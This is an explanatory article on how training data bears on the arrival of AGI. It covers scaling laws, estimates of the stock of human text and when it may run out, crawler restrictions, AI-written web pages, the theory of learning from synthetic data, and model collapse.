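# How training data could change when AGI and superintelligence arrive: data volume, complexity, synthetic data, automated annotation and multimodal data

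## How training data can bear on the date of AGI

Training data is the material an AI system learns from, such as text, computer code, images, video, records of actions, and problems with a way to check the answers. It is one of the main inputs to AI development, alongside computing power ("compute") and better algorithms. For years, developers have improved large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, by increasing model size, compute and data together. Compute can grow as long as companies keep buying chips, but the stock of human writing grows slowly. Researchers have therefore asked whether a lack of data will delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), and whether new ways of making or using data could bring it sooner.

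Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI that clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead sets the threshold for AGI at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores AI systems from 0 to 100 per cent on the kinds of test that psychologists give to people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists several definitions of AGI and criticises each, partly on the ground that human cognition is not general. The choice of definition affects how much relevant training data exists. People have written down a great deal of what an educated adult knows, but much less of how a skilled accountant or engineer works from day to day, and there is no record of what a superintelligence would do.

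### What each stage of training uses

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that average about three quarters of an English word. Token counts vary slightly with the tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, because each tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary and a smaller vocabulary splits the same book into more tokens.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the data. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is already in the text. Developers track progress by validation loss, the model's average error on text they kept out of training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an account of a family of open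 models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports that the largest model, with 375 billion parameters, was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It was then trained on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, in a stage that developers call mid-training.

Fine-tuning continues with demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a good response for the model to imitate. The K2-Horizon team used 330 billion tokens of demonstrations for the largest model, and other AI models wrote most of them. Some developers add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers to the same request.

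In reinforcement learning, the model gets problems without example answers to imitate. It makes several attempts at each, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Algebra software compares mathematical answers with the reference, test cases check code, and a language model grades open-ended conversation.

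*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's pre-training at 5.93 trillion tokens and everything after mid-training at 45 billion, less than one per cent as much. The reinforcement learning of its reasoning model used only about 105,000 problems, but training on them takes a lot of compute. For the larger Olmo model, generating attempts at the problems took roughly five times as much compute as learning from those attempts. A model also learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all succeed or all fail, because no attempt beats the average. Ettinger and colleagues had their smaller model try each problem eight times beforehand, and removed those it solved more than 62.5 per cent of the time. A set of problems that suits one model will therefore be partly useless to a stronger one.

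### The scaling law

Pre-training has a regularity that makes the value of data calculable, at least roughly. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitted the results with one formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The formula is called the Chinchilla law, after a model that the team built to test its advice. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026). E is the loss that no model can remove, because language is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the loss from a model being too small to hold all the patterns in the text. B/D^b is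 the loss from having too little text to learn those patterns from.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a formula for the best split and notes that its two exponents are nearly equal in practice. In that case, N and D should each grow as the square root of compute, and their ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter.

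*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants from 240 of the original results and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model-size term is 0.0815 and the data term is 0.0752, so the loss is 0.157 above the floor. The table shows how far more compute closes that gap when the developer enlarges model and data equally, and when D cannot grow and all the extra compute goes into a larger model.

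| Training compute | Gap above the floor, data growing | Gap above the floor, data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| 100 times as much | 0.069 | 0.092 |
| 10,000 times as much | 0.030 | 0.078 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.075 |

When data grows, each hundredfold increase in compute removes more than half of the remaining gap. When data is fixed, the first hundredfold increase removes about two fifths of the gap, and the second removes only a seventh of what remains. No amount of compute can bring the gap below 0.075 in that case, because extra compute reduces only the term that was already shrinking.

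The lower rows of the table are only a rough guide. They extrapolate far beyond the original experiments, which stopped at models of about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. Lovelace and colleagues also point out that the law treats every token as new, whereas a developer who runs short of data can train on the same text several times. The formula predicts loss, but not how much a given drop in loss improves a model's skill.

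Demand for text can exceed 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only in that sense. A company that will serve a model to millions of users wants a small one, because small models are cheap to run, and trains it on far more text to make up for its size. The 7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model was trained on about 22 trillion tokens, more than 3,000 per parameter.

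### Five levers and three kinds of shortage

A lever here is any input to AI development that could make AGI arrive sooner or later. Five levers concern data. The volume of human data is the amount of text and code that people have produced and developers can obtain. Dataset complexity is how much learnable structure the data holds, as distinct from its size and from random noise. A short proof may hold much more of this structure than a record of a million coin tosses, which has none. Synthetic data is training data that a model or a program produces. Automated annotation is the use of models to label, grade or filter data, which people used to do themselves. Multimodal data comes from images, video and robots, and can carry information that nobody has put into words.

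Which changes to training data matter depends on what is missing. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three kinds of shortage. In a quantity shortage, developers have too little of a kind of data they already hold, such as encyclopedia articles or coding exercises of the same difficulty. In a quality shortage, the data covers the right skill but shows too little of it. An expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems might fix this, as might a filter that removes bad examples. In a coverage shortage, developers have no data for some skill. Forethought's example is a developer who has plenty of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

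More human text mainly relieves the first shortage. Data complexity and annotation affect the second, and video and robot data affect the third. Synthetic data could in principle help with all three, but a model that has seen no examples of a skill is unlikely to generate good training data for it.

Models could also become able to learn from less data. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, and people are far more sample-efficient than current models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares a small language model, which acquired a fair command of English grammar after about 300 billion tokens, with a child, who has met about 100 million words by the age of 13. The gap is three to four orders of magnitude, though the paper notes that the comparison is rough because children also see, touch and get answers back. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained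 models on transcripts of what individual small children heard. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar but lagged on meaning and knowledge of the world, and results varied considerably between children's transcripts. Present methods therefore need more than the speech a child hears to match what a child learns. Children show that it is possible to learn from much less text, although their way of learning may depend on other senses.

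### From data to years

Results about data come in many units. A fairly simple way to compare them is by how long each improvement would postpone a shortage of unique data, meaning data counted once no matter how many times the model trains on it.

Suppose that a standard method needs D₀ unique tokens for today's largest models, that this need grows g-fold a year, and that the stock of usable text is S. The need reaches the stock after t years, when D₀ × g^t = S, which gives t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g. Now suppose a better method gets as much out of each token as the standard one gets out of k tokens. This k is the method's data multiplier. The need falls to D₀ × g^t / k, and the shortage arrives at ln(kS/D₀) / ln g instead. Subtract the first date from the second and the delay is

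ln k / ln g years.

The size of the stock has dropped out. That is convenient, because estimates of the stock differ by large factors.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) combines the 6ND rule with 20 tokens per parameter to get D = √(20C/6), where C is training compute. Data needs therefore grow as the square root of compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth of pre-training compute at fourfold a year, so data needs double each year (g = 2), and doubling data efficiency offsets one year of that growth. The paper's best training recipe, tested on a small corpus, had a data-efficiency multiplier of 5.17, which would offset about 2.4 years of growth if it holds at full scale.

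Other measurements give different values. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In its data on published models, language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, faster than the square-root rule implies.

| Basis for g | g | Delay if k = 2 | Delay if k = 5.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
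| Compute growing 4× a year (Kim and colleagues) | 2.0 | 1.0 year | 2.4 years |
| Compute growing 5× a year (Epoch AI) | 2.2 | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| Dataset sizes growing 3.7× a year (Epoch AI) | 3.7 | 0.5 years | 1.3 years |

The figure of 3.7 probably overstates future growth. Early models such as GPT-3 used only one or two tokens per parameter, and some of the later increase was a one-time correction. Training runs have also been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach an economic limit of nine months around 2027. Compute may grow more slowly after that, in which case each doubling of efficiency would save more time. The conversions in later sections use g = 2 as a reasonable middle value.

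The formula roughly agrees with a fuller simulation by Villalobos and colleagues. They modelled developers using five times the usual number of tokens per parameter, which raises data needs by √5 at a given compute budget. The formula brings the shortage forward by 1.2 years, and their simulation brought it forward by about one. Growth in the stock of data makes little difference. Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by 3 per cent a year, which lengthens a one-year delay by about two weeks.

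The conversion works for shortages of quantity but is of little use for the other two kinds. A method that makes each token as useful as five doesn't help with a skill for which there is no data.

Postponing a data shortage by a year does not necessarily bring AGI forward by a year, because data may not be the binding constraint. If the text would last until 2032 but chips and algorithms would be good enough for AGI in 2030, making the text last until 2034 changes nothing. More text also changes nothing if AGI depends on a skill for which no data exists. Even a shortage that does bind may only slow progress, since developers turn to whatever else works. In Forethought's interpretation, limited high-quality web text held progress back in 2025 compared with a world that had more of it, but the overall pace kept up because reinforcement learning contributed part of the progress. The formula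 gives the number of years a stock of data lasts, and converting that into a change in the date of AGI requires a further argument about what else is scarce at the time.

### Kinds of evidence

By counting existing text and projecting demand, researchers can estimate roughly when demand for training text will match the existing supply if trends continue, but they can't tell from this what developers will do next. Researchers can also deduce results from stated assumptions, for instance about whether a model can gain anything from its own output, though these results are only as reliable as the assumptions.

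Controlled experiments give the best evidence of cause, because researchers change one thing and hold the rest constant, but these experiments are small. Lovelace and colleagues worked with models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, and the largest K2-Horizon model is 375 times the size of their largest. Records of working systems show that a method works at full scale, but the developers changed many things at once, so it is unclear how much of the result came from the data.

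Retrospective estimates try to measure how much of past progress came from data, algorithms and compute. They depend on fitted formulas, which can be wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting software behind one of the original Chinchilla estimates had stopped too early. The faulty constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter instead of the correct 20, an error that would shift a projected data shortage by almost a year. Forecasts are the only evidence that gives a date for AGI itself. They record what informed people expect and why. Readers can check the reasons now but must wait to check the date.

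## Counts of human text and projections of when it runs out

The best-known estimate of how much human text exists comes from Epoch AI, where Villalobos and colleagues published it in 2022 and heavily revised it in 2024. They estimated how much public text is good enough to train on and how fast training sets will grow, then projected the year when text will "run out", meaning that a single training run would need the whole usable stock. Training doesn't use text up, so later models can train on the same stock, but they won't have more text to train on as their compute grows.

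### The size of the stock

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so the team estimated the size of Google's index from word frequencies. If a word occurs on one page in a thousand in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. The team did this with 100 words, some common and some rare, and got a median estimate of 250 billion pages. The method is fairly crude. Google's programming interface, which the team used, gives result counts about twice as high as those on the ordinary search page for the same words.

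The average page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, or about 1,750 tokens at roughly 4 bytes each. Multiplying that by the middle estimate of the number of pages gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The team's simulation, which draws each quantity from its whole range, gives a median of 510 trillion.

Much of that text is junk, such as spam, menus and duplicates. In one experiment that Villalobos and colleagues relied on, models did best when trained on only the best tenth of a raw web crawl. The team concluded that between 10 and 40 per cent of web text is usable once duplicates are removed. They then multiplied the stock by three to five, because a model can gain from training on the same text several times.

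| Step | Middle value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in Google's index | 250 billion | 100 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| Plain text per page | 7,000 bytes | 6,100 to 8,200 |
| Bytes per token | 4 | 2 to 5 |
| Raw stock of tokens | 510 trillion | 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion |
| Share of good enough quality | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Gain from repetition | 3.9× | 3× to 5× |
| Effective stock | about 400 trillion | |

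Villalobos and colleagues gave only ranges for quality and repetition, so the middle values here are the geometric means of those ranges. The product is close to their published estimate, which is on the order of 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

About three quarters of the 300 trillion tokens is therefore repetition. The number of distinct, good-quality tokens is closer to 75 or 100 trillion, which is the fairer figure to compare with a training set used for a single pass.

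As a check, the team also calculated a second total from the number of internet users. They estimated that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, scaled that figure to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years. This total is 3,100 trillion tokens, but it includes everything behind a login and is not adjusted for quality, so it is only an upper bound.

### When demand reaches the stock

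The team projected demand in two ways. The first projection extrapolates the past growth of training sets, which was 2.4-fold a year across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The largest published training sets at the end of that period held around 10 trillion tokens. The second projection forecasts the compute in the largest training run each year, allowing for limits on money and hardware, and converts it into tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The two projections agree until about 2030, after which the second grows more slowly.

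Villalobos and colleagues gave the two equal weight. Their median estimate is that a training set will be as large as the stock of human text in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval of 2026 to 2032. That training run would take about 5 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, a thousand times their estimate for GPT-4.

Simple arithmetic gives the same middle date. A training set that grows 2.4-fold a year from 10 trillion tokens in 2024 reaches 300 trillion in 3.9 years. The same calculation shows why the range of dates is narrow even though the size of the stock is so uncertain. A stock of 100 trillion tokens would last 2.6 years and one of 1,000 trillion would last 5.3, so a tenfold error in counting the web moves the date by less than three years. Most of the remaining spread comes from uncertainty about demand, which may grow more slowly than it has so far.

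All of this assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers instead overtrain, meaning they train a smaller model on more text than that ratio prescribes, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so halving a model's size halves the computation per token. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about 11 times the usual ratio.

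To estimate how far overtraining might go, Villalobos and colleagues solved for the most profitable ratio in a simple model of the market, in which customers buy more when answers are better or cheaper. The result depended almost entirely on how strongly customers respond, and ranged from hardly any overtraining to overtraining by a factor of 100. With a fixed amount of compute, a ratio 100 times higher means ten times as many tokens, and the stock would have run out in 2025. With fivefold overtraining, it would run out in 2027.

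### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that developers would have used all high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 version moved that date to 2028, almost entirely because of a higher estimate of the supply of text.

In 2022 the team assumed that good training data was about half web text and half curated material such as books and scientific papers, which gave an estimated stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers later showed that carefully filtered web text could train better models than curated collections, and since there is far more of it, the estimate grew fivefold. Experiments with repeated text raised it by a further factor of two to five.

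Together with smaller changes, these findings raised the estimate from 10 trillion to 300 trillion. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a thirtyfold increase delays the date by 3.9 years, which is almost exactly how far it moved. The web had barely grown in the meantime, but researchers had learned more about which text is useful. A count made today could be revised for the same reason. A better filter would move the date later again. The date could also move earlier if repetition turned out to help large models less than it helps the small ones in the experiments.

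### What developers have reported

Developers have since published enough figures to partly test the projections. *Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot, reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pre-training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made the successor, Kimi K2.5, by training a version of Kimi K2 on 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a corpus of 25 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports training a smaller model on 32 trillion tokens and a larger one on 33 trillion, which is among the largest totals any developer has published.

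Other recent models used much less. *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can merge several words into one token. The same text would be more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenizers the team compared it with.

Training sets grew from 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 in 2024 to 33 trillion for DeepSeek in 2026, a little more than doubling in two years. The historical trend of 2.4-fold growth a year would have produced nearly a sixfold increase. From 33 trillion in mid-2026, a training set would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2028 if growth returns to that trend, in 2029 if needs double each year, and in about 2032 if the recent pace of these open models continues. The published figures are therefore consistent with the later half of Epoch AI's range and do not support its earliest dates.

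They may understate what the leading companies do, however. OpenAI and Google did not publish the size of the training sets for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so Villalobos and colleagues inferred about 13 trillion tokens from estimates of compute. A richer company might also go much further than DeepSeek. DeepSeek's larger model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. By the 6ND rule, training took about 10²⁵ operations, with about 670 tokens per active parameter. If a developer with a hundred times as much compute kept to that ratio, it would need 330 trillion tokens, the entire estimated stock. The usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models without experts, so it is hard to say how overtrained DeepSeek's model is. Still, heavy overtraining and ample compute could exhaust the stock several years before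 2032.

The totals are also hard to interpret because they are not all counted the same way. Our World in Data (2026), which draws on Epoch AI's figures, counts only unique data, while a developer's figure for the tokens in a training run can include repeats.

The totals also include a lot of text that didn't come from the web. Web and question-answering text makes up about a quarter of the roughly 21.6 terabytes of training data that the *K2-Horizon* team released. The rest is mostly solutions to mathematical problems, reasoning about code, planning exercises, games and rewritten text. A source's share of the released bytes can differ from its share of the tokens used in training, because developers train on some sources more heavily than others. Even so, a 17-trillion-token training set may contain far fewer than 17 trillion tokens of human web text.

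For most models, nobody outside the company can make this correction. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models against 24 disclosure criteria. Developers stated the size of the data for 37 of the models, but only three models' documentation met the criterion on subject matter and only two met the one on languages. In 24 comparisons of a later release with an earlier one from the same developer, the later release scored lower in 11 and higher in six.

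### Restrictions, private text and machine-written pages

Counts of existing text include text that website owners may try to stop developers from using. Since 2023, many owners have done so by adding instructions for crawlers (the programs that copy web pages) to stay away, or by changing their terms of use. Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group that audits AI datasets, measured the effect on three widely used collections, Nature reported in December 2024. In the best and most heavily used part of those collections, the share of tokens from sites that restrict crawlers rose from less than 3 per cent in 2023 to between 20 and 33 per cent in 2024.

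That is a large change in a year, but it has little effect on when the text runs out. If data needs double each year, losing a third of the stock brings the shortage forward by seven months. The real loss could be smaller, because developers may still have copies of sites they collected before the restrictions. It could also be larger than the token count implies, because the restrictions cover some of the best text.

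Lawsuits mostly affect the price of text. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and eight newspapers owned by Alden Global Capital followed in April 2024. The defence is that it is fair use for an AI system to learn from public text as a person does. If a judgment or settlement obliged developers to pay, the text would still exist, and a company that spends billions on chips could buy a licence. OpenAI told *Nature* that it already obtained non-public data through partnerships. Longpre expected academics to suffer most, in which case payment would hinder university research more than the companies most likely to build AGI.

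Private text could enlarge the stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much people post on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, scaled this up using each platform's share of web traffic, and got about 760 trillion tokens for all closed platforms. Meta's messaging apps alone carried 100 billion messages a day in 2020, or 165 trillion tokens a year at four or five tokens per message. Email might add 625 trillion tokens if one message in ten is unique.

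Adding text from closed platforms and private messages to a generous count of the indexed web brings the total to 3,000 trillion tokens, and the team calculated that this would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. Even that estimate is optimistic, because training on private messages would seriously breach users' privacy, chat is probably lower in quality than web pages, and the data is split among rival companies, so no developer could get all of it.

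Company records, such as meeting recordings, drafts and correspondence, might fill gaps in what training data covers, which matters more than the amount of text they would add. Companies differ in whether they allow training on such records. Nature found that the terms of the video-conferencing service Zoom ruled out training on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trained on recordings after removing identifying details.

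Paying people to write is possible too, but not on this scale. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

The public web also contains a growing amount of AI-generated text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran about 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl through an AI-text detector. The detector flagged 10 per cent of pages collected in July 2026. It also flagged about 1 per cent of commercial pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which suggests roughly how often it mistakes human writing for AI-generated text.

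The share was over a third among pages dated after ChatGPT's release. That figure is less certain because only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date and those pages are not a random selection, according to the Pew Research Center's account of the method.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a higher overall figure, just under a quarter of crawlable pages in August 2026. The study used the same detector but corrected for the detector's errors and for differences between the sample and the whole web, which probably explains part of the gap. The figure includes pages that AI edited as well as pages that AI wrote.

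Machine-written pages leave the stock of older human text intact but make it harder to add to. Epoch AI assumed that the stock grows by up to 10 per cent a year, but much of what now appears on the web would not qualify as human text. Developers also have to pay for filtering. The DeepSeek team removed mass-produced and templated pages from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, the loss of quality and variety that can follow when models train on the output of earlier models.

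The table converts these changes into time, with data needs doubling each year.

| Change in the stock | Size of the stock afterwards | Effect on the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the text becomes unavailable | 0.8× | 4 months earlier |
| A third becomes unavailable | 0.67× | 7 months earlier |
| Developers discard a quarter because AI may have written it | 0.75× | 5 months earlier |
| Closed platforms and private messages become available | 3× | 1.6 years later |
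| The stock turns out ten times larger | 10× | 3.3 years later |

### The shortage of Chinese text

The amount of text available differs greatly between languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports W3Techs figures that put Chinese at only 1.3 per cent of web content and English at nearly half. At that share, Chinese would account for about 4 trillion tokens of the 300-trillion-token stock, an eighth of what DeepSeek used. However, estimates of each language's share of the web vary widely, and those that Villalobos and colleagues cite for English range from 20 to 59 per cent. Much Chinese writing is also on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share data with outside developers, and Chinese publishers have begun to forbid AI training on their work.

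The shortage of Chinese text probably does little to limit the general ability of Chinese developers' models, because they can train on English as well. DeepSeek's larger model, before any fine-tuning, scored 90.8 and 93.1 per cent on two collections of Chinese exam questions and 90.1 per cent on the best-known English one. The tests differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but there is no obvious handicap in Chinese. The shortage probably matters more for local knowledge and style.

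Beijing's response fits this reading. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 in fields including manufacturing, energy, health care, finance, farming, self-driving cars and robots. The plan targets records of practical work, which are scarce in every language, rather than more general Chinese prose. If it succeeds, it will reduce gaps in coverage that counts of web tokens do not measure.

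### The value of a token

Two models can learn very different amounts from nearly the same number of tokens. DeepSeek's smaller and larger models differ by only 3 per cent in training tokens. On a test of short factual questions, the smaller one scored 30 per cent and the larger one 55, whereas on school mathematics they scored 91 and 93. Both models' training text contained the facts, but the larger model retained more of them. The benefit of another trillion tokens therefore depends on the model and the skill, and can't be estimated from a count of web text alone.

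Models could keep improving for a time after developers reach the limit of the stock. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to estimate what would happen if data stayed at 300 trillion tokens and developers put all further compute into larger models. The gains could match those from up to a hundredfold increase in compute under normal scaling, but developers would have to use between 100 and 1,000 times as much compute to get them. Progress would continue at a falling rate for another three to six years before levelling off, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if the shortage came in 2028. The team did not expect models to reach this plateau. They argued that as text became scarce, developers would spend much more on finding substitutes and would probably succeed.

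## Theory: what a model can learn from machine-made data

Model-written text is the most plentiful substitute for human text. The strongest theoretical objection to training on it is that a model can only rearrange what it learned from people, so its output cannot teach a later model anything new.

### The data-processing objection

Information theory has an exact version of this objection, the data-processing inequality. Let W be some fact about the world, X the human text that bears on it, and Y the text that a model writes after training on X. The mutual information I(X;W) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only through X, then

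I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W).

Suppose human-written documents contain two measurements of a mountain's height. A model can average them and write a thousand pages about the result, but someone who already has both measurements learns nothing more about the mountain from those pages.

Random sampling doesn't avoid the problem. Computers sample text with pseudorandom number generators, which expand a short random seed into a long string of random-looking digits. Once the seed is fixed, the whole process is deterministic, and deterministic processing cannot increase information in the classical sense.

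Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept the mathematics but not the conclusion about synthetic data. The classical measures assume a learner with unlimited computation. Such a learner would gain nothing from a worked solution to a chess problem, because it could derive every possible game from the rules. Real learners can't do that, so they may gain a lot from the solution.

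Their main example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of chess and the training algorithm both fit in a short program, so by classical measures the trained network holds hardly more information than that program. Yet AlphaZero played better than any person, and its weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. It took thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to produce this knowledge, which nobody could have learned just by reading the rules.

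### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues divide the information in a dataset X into a structured part and a random part. They consider every program P that can assign a probability to the data within a time limit T, and pick the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of further bits needed to specify the data once the program is known. Epiplexity is the length of P*, so it measures the patterns worth storing. Time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*, which measures the detail that no program can predict within the time limit.

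A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little entropy and little epiplexity. A record of coin tosses has high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues proved that the same is true of the output of a cryptographic pseudorandom generator, even from a seed of only 256 bits, because no fast program can tell it from coin tosses. A deterministic program can therefore create information for a learner with limited computation, though only of the random kind.

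They proved much less about structure. One theorem shows that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, which is very slow, but it gives no way to construct them. They think it is likely that a short program can generate data with far more structure than the program itself contains, but this is a conjecture based on examples and measurements.

One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives a step if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. With enough computation, an observer can predict the grid a thousand steps ahead by applying this rule a thousand times. An observer without enough computation to do this has to learn how common patterns behave. Blocks stay still, gliders travel across the grid, and collisions have regular outcomes. Describing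 these patterns takes a longer program than stating the rule, so the same data has more epiplexity for the observer with less computation. The team has not proved that the Game of Life meets its formal definition of such emergence, but it found the expected result when it trained models on a simpler cellular automaton.

Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity from the loss curve of a neural network. Early in training, the model uses more bits to encode each token than it will at the end, and the excess reflects what it has yet to learn. The estimate is the sum of these excesses, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 10 bits per token to 4 over a million tokens, the area is a triangle of ½ × 6 × 1 million = 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. The area is zero for random data because the loss never falls,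 and small for very simple data because the loss falls at once.

For ordinary text and a model of unlimited size, the Chinchilla law puts the area after D tokens at B × D^(1−b) × b/(1−b). With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, this is about 9 gigabytes for a trillion tokens, or roughly 2.5 per cent of all the information in the text. Ten times as much text would contain only 4.3 times as much structure. These figures are rough, because a more rigorous method that Finzi and colleagues also tried usually gives values several times lower, though it ranks datasets in much the same order.

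Epiplexity measures how much structure a model can learn from data, but the team stresses that this doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task. A model could learn a great deal about gliders and be no better at accounting. The original objection still holds for facts that nobody recorded, since computation can't recover a measurement nobody made. Synthetic data can therefore help most where the answers follow from things already known, as in mathematics, programming and games. By itself it can't fix a coverage shortage, such as the missing records of how people build financial spreadsheets.

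### Model collapse in a simple case

Model collapse comes from errors that build up over several generations of models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how rare cases disappear first and the output later bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is that any finite sample leaves some things out, but errors can also arise because a model is too simple for the data or its training misses the best fit.

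A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, is enough to show how this works. It is defined by just its mean and its variance, which measures spread. Suppose the real distribution has a variance of 1.

1. Fit: take ten real observations, and set the model's mean to their average and its variance to their average squared distance from that mean.
2. Sample: draw ten new observations from the model.
3. Refit: discard the old observations, fit a new model to the new ones, and repeat.

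Ten sampled points lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the variance fitted to them is on average nine tenths of the true variance. Turgeman and Tirer (2026) note in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* that, for n points, the first fit multiplies the variance by (n − 1)/n on average. When new data replaces old, the same loss recurs in every generation.

The table shows the average variance when new data replace earlier observations and when the modeller keeps all of them. The last two columns come from Turgeman and Tirer's equations for accumulated data, with ten observations added per generation.

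| Generation | Old data replaced | All data kept, new data synthetic | All data kept, half of new data real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Under replacement, the variance the model loses becomes error in its mean. By generation 50, the model produces nearly the same number every time, and that number is typically about one standard deviation from the true mean.

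Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n when estimating variance, which stops the average variance from shrinking but doesn't prevent collapse. Each generation still multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a fall outweighs a rise of the same percentage. For example, a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues proved that with a fixed sample size the variance goes to zero with probability 1.

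Larger samples slow this down a lot. With 1,000 observations per generation, the average variance takes about 700 generations to halve. But models trained on trillions of tokens can still lose information, because language contains many rare things. If one document in a million mentions a certain fact, a sample of a million documents has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample can't pass the fact on.

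### The original language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a real language model, Meta's OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on those continuations. They repeated this for nine generations, in five runs.

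The team measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on real text. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, it rose by 20 to 28 points. When the team mixed in a random tenth of the original data at each generation, the models got only slightly worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, an early model continued with more architecture, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

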